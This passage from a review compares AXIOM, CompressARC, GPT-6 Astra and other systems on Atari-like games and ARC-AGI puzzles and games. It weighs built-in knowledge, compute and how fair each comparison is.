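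Removing the information gain raised the score in eight of the ten games. Collisions are informative at first, so a curious agent keeps causing them and loses a point each time. The −7 in Cross is misleading, however, because the agent without curiosity didn't learn to cross the busy road, as the game requires. It gave up after a few collisions and got the best score in the table by standing at the roadside, where it lost no points. Curiosity did help AXIOM earn rewards sooner in Bounce, and the researchers expect it to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find.

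They also tried setting by hand how close two objects must be to interact, instead of letting AXIOM learn it. This extra knowledge raised the score in nine of the ten games, but the best distance differed between games, so someone has to provide it for each one.

In another test, the researchers changed the objects' colours halfway through. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types, so its score often dropped before recovering. Because its variables have readable meanings, the researchers could make it ignore colour, which prevented the drop in some games. This couldn't work in Fruits, where the fruits and the dangerous rocks have the same shape.

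AXIOM's model has 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its advantage in computing time is less clear. The paper reports about 30 minutes per game for AXIOM and BBF and 2.5 hours for DreamerV3, all on one A100 graphics processor. But the paper's per-step times add up to about 90 minutes per game for AXIOM when it considers 512 plans, as it did in the main tests.

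### Learning a game as a table of transitions

*From pixels to planning* (Friston and colleagues, 2024) describes models with several levels, which VERSES's *Research Summary* calls renormalised generative models. A state at one level represents a combination of states at the level below and how they change over a short time, so higher levels describe larger areas and longer periods. The paper demonstrates these models on image classification, video and music compression, and Atari-like games. Friston and colleagues built in the assumption that neighbouring pixels should be grouped.

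Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, drop that assumption. Nine of the ten authors have VERSES affiliations. They designed a game on a grid of 12 × 9 pixels, in which a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks out rows of targets. Only the central targets earn a reward, and falling bombs can hit the paddle. Learning has three phases:

1. The program watches 10,000 frames of random play. It groups the game's 111 inputs by how much mutual information they share. The inputs are the 108 pixels and separate signals for reward, punishment and the paddle's position.
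2. It watches short random games that include a reward and records each new transition between states. It then deletes states that bring punishment, and those with no path to or from a reward within 32 transitions.
3. Once it knows routes between any two of at least 64 rewarded states, it starts to play. It always takes the shortest known route to a reward.

The second phase took about 170 games of 100 frames. The program then played 50 games of 200 frames and got the maximum 11 rewards in every one, with no losses. When the researchers stopped the second phase at 32 rewarded states, the program began to miss the ball after about 200 frames.

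The perfect score is impressive, but it was not compared with any other system's. A simple reinforcement learner would have been an easy baseline, because the game has only 69,984 possible states and three actions, few enough to store a value for every combination in a table. The 170 games count only random games that included a reward, so the total amount of play was probably larger.

The approach has further limits, most of which Friston and colleagues acknowledge. The program can use only transitions it has already encountered, because it does not encode that nearby positions behave alike. It would be very unlikely to learn chess, because it searches for loops that return to rewarded states, and checkmate ends the game. The first phase compares inputs only two at a time, so it would miss the dependence in the exclusive-or triple.

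### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu introduced in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), tests compression more directly because it starts with no training. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

For each puzzle, CompressARC creates a new decoder with about 76,000 random weights and a set of latent variables. It then trains them on that puzzle alone, using the two parts of a variational autoencoder's loss:

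cost of leaving the prior + reconstruction error on the known grids

CompressARC describes only one puzzle, so it needs no encoder and adjusts the mean and spread of each latent variable directly. The decoder outputs every grid in the puzzle, including the missing answer, which doesn't count towards the loss. CompressARC's answer is therefore whatever the decoder produces for the missing grid from a short description of the known ones.

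In one puzzle that Liao and Gu describe, light-blue lines divide a black grid into nine boxes. The solution keeps the lines and colours the middle box magenta, the box above it red, the one below blue, the one on the left yellow and the one on the right green. The corners stay black. CompressARC's answer develops as follows:

| Training steps | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| 50 | The light-blue lines are in place |
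| 150 | Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same colour |
| 200 | Patches of colour stop at the lines, and the corners are black |
| 350 | The four side boxes have the right colours, but the middle box doesn't |
| 1,500 | The grid is essentially finished |

Counting bits shows why compression helps. There are nine colours besides black, so there are 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 ways to give the four side boxes different colours, and specifying one takes about 11.6 bits. A description that lists the colours separately for each example uses 11.6 bits per example, while one that links each colour to a direction uses them only once. The second description is shorter, and it also determines the colours in the missing grid.

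The network's design makes such descriptions easy to find. It treats all colours alike, and all rotations and reflections of the grid alike, unless the latent variables distinguish them. It also has layers that move information along rows, columns and diagonals. Like AXIOM, CompressARC needs no training data beforehand but has a lot of built-in knowledge about its task.

With two guesses per puzzle, CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the easier training puzzles. Each puzzle took about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. CompressARC can fill in missing areas and crop shapes, but has trouble with counting and rules that take many steps. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, says networks that learn a single task in this way are extremely small for their performance.

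On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, CompressARC scored about 4% without prior training. The best entry in the 2025 Kaggle competition reached 24% on a hidden set of puzzles, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. That entry also adapted to each puzzle, but it started from a pretrained language model. Competitors had a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, so both systems used little computing power. Most of the difference in their scores therefore probably comes from prior training and design.

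### From 0.26% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test replaced the puzzles with turn-based games that have no instructions. A player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. The score depends partly on how many actions the player uses compared with people. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans scored 100% and the leading AI models scored 0.26% at the launch on 25 March.

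| System | Conditions | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch, March 2026 | Launch results | 0.26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Standard harness | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard harness | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The last two rows also use different reasoning settings, but at the same "max" setting the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, so how it kept track of its earlier work made a large difference.

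The earlier models' failures fit the idea that good play requires a compact model of the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had difficulty compressing them at all. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by the sixth step that one action rotated a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan for painting the target. The report uses "compression" informally, though, and doesn't measure it in bits.

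While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself short, code-like notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. These figures come from the Provider Adapter at the max setting. ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and well-defined goals.

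Astra's score is a success for free energy only in the broad sense that includes language-model pretraining. Astra's makers did not design it around active inference or CorEx. Such models are also trained with reinforcement learning, so the score doesn't measure how much prediction alone contributed.

The top three open-source entries up to 30 June 2026 were smaller systems, and they also all used existing language models or models that handle both text and images. The winner, The Duck, used a 27-billion-parameter model that writes and runs Python code as it plays. Its developers told ARC Prize that hand-made tools worsened its performance, whereas extra built-in knowledge improved AXIOM's.

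### Active inference on the same games

AIX Global Innovations, which sells AI systems, describes its Seed IQ system as "based on Active Inference". The company's *ARC AGI BENCHMARK* claims that Seed IQ scored 100% on three public preview games on 15 March 2026, shortly before the launch. It also claims that Seed IQ scored 95% after the games changed on 21 March, taking 681 actions over 20 levels.

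These scores come from three games that anyone could play in advance, not from official tests on hidden games. In the full set, 25 of the 135 games are still public. The company tested Seed IQ on the two earlier versions of ARC with puzzles from its own simulator, so those results are hard to compare with anyone else's. ARC Prize's reports on the launch, the June prizes and GPT-6 Astra include no score for an active-inference system.

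Other results show that a high score on public games can mean little. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported in August 2026 that an agent using GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. A smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, then scored 96% after reading manuals that the first agent had written. With the manuals, the smaller model didn't have to discover the rules, and discovering them is most of what the test is meant to measure.

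Scores on a few games also may not carry over to the rest. StochasticGoose won a 2025 preview competition on three private games with 12.58%, but AIX's page lists it at only 0.25% on the official leaderboard in March 2026. AIX attributes the drop to the added difficulty and says Seed IQ coped with it. Only an official run on the hidden games could confirm that claim.

### Which comparisons are fair?

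The systems differ in what they learned beforehand, what their designers built in and how much computing they used:

| System | Training before the test | Built-in knowledge | Computing during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIOM | None | Objects, simple motion, nearby interactions | 30 to 90 minutes per game on one A100 |
| BBF | None | Network design suited to images | About 30 minutes per game on one A100 |
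| DreamerV3 | None | Network design suited to images | About 2.5 hours per game on one A100 |
| CompressARC | None | Symmetries of grids and colours, movement along lines | About 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming card |
| GPT-6 Astra | Large-scale pretraining and reinforcement learning | Little that is specific to these games | $17,000 to $50,000 per evaluation |

AXIOM and its deep-learning rivals were compared over the same number of game steps, but AXIOM started with more built-in knowledge. A neural agent with built-in knowledge of objects would make a fairer comparison. Heins and colleagues mention several such agents but didn't test any. AXIOM also received the full 210 × 160 image, while BBF and DreamerV3 received versions shrunk to 84 × 84 and 96 × 96 pixels, which may have hidden small details. The games' simple shapes and motions suit AXIOM's assumptions, so a test designed by someone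 else would be more convincing.

The fairest test of expected free energy itself compares AXIOM with and without information gain, using the same model, data and games. The version that pursued only reward usually scored higher. A similar test of the learning objective would keep AXIOM's four mixture models but fit them with a different objective. Without that test, AXIOM's success could be due to its assumptions about objects rather than to free energy.

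Astra's comparison with people is fair in the number of actions but not in cost or experience. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The test also doesn't adjust for what people and Astra already knew, although Chollet's definition of intelligence requires this.

Two direct tests would fill most of the remaining gap. One is to have a current language model play each Gameworld game for the same 10,000 steps, ideally with new shapes and rules that it can't recognise from its training. The other is to run AXIOM on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, where it would lack frequent rewards and have to find goals that may be more than 32 steps away.
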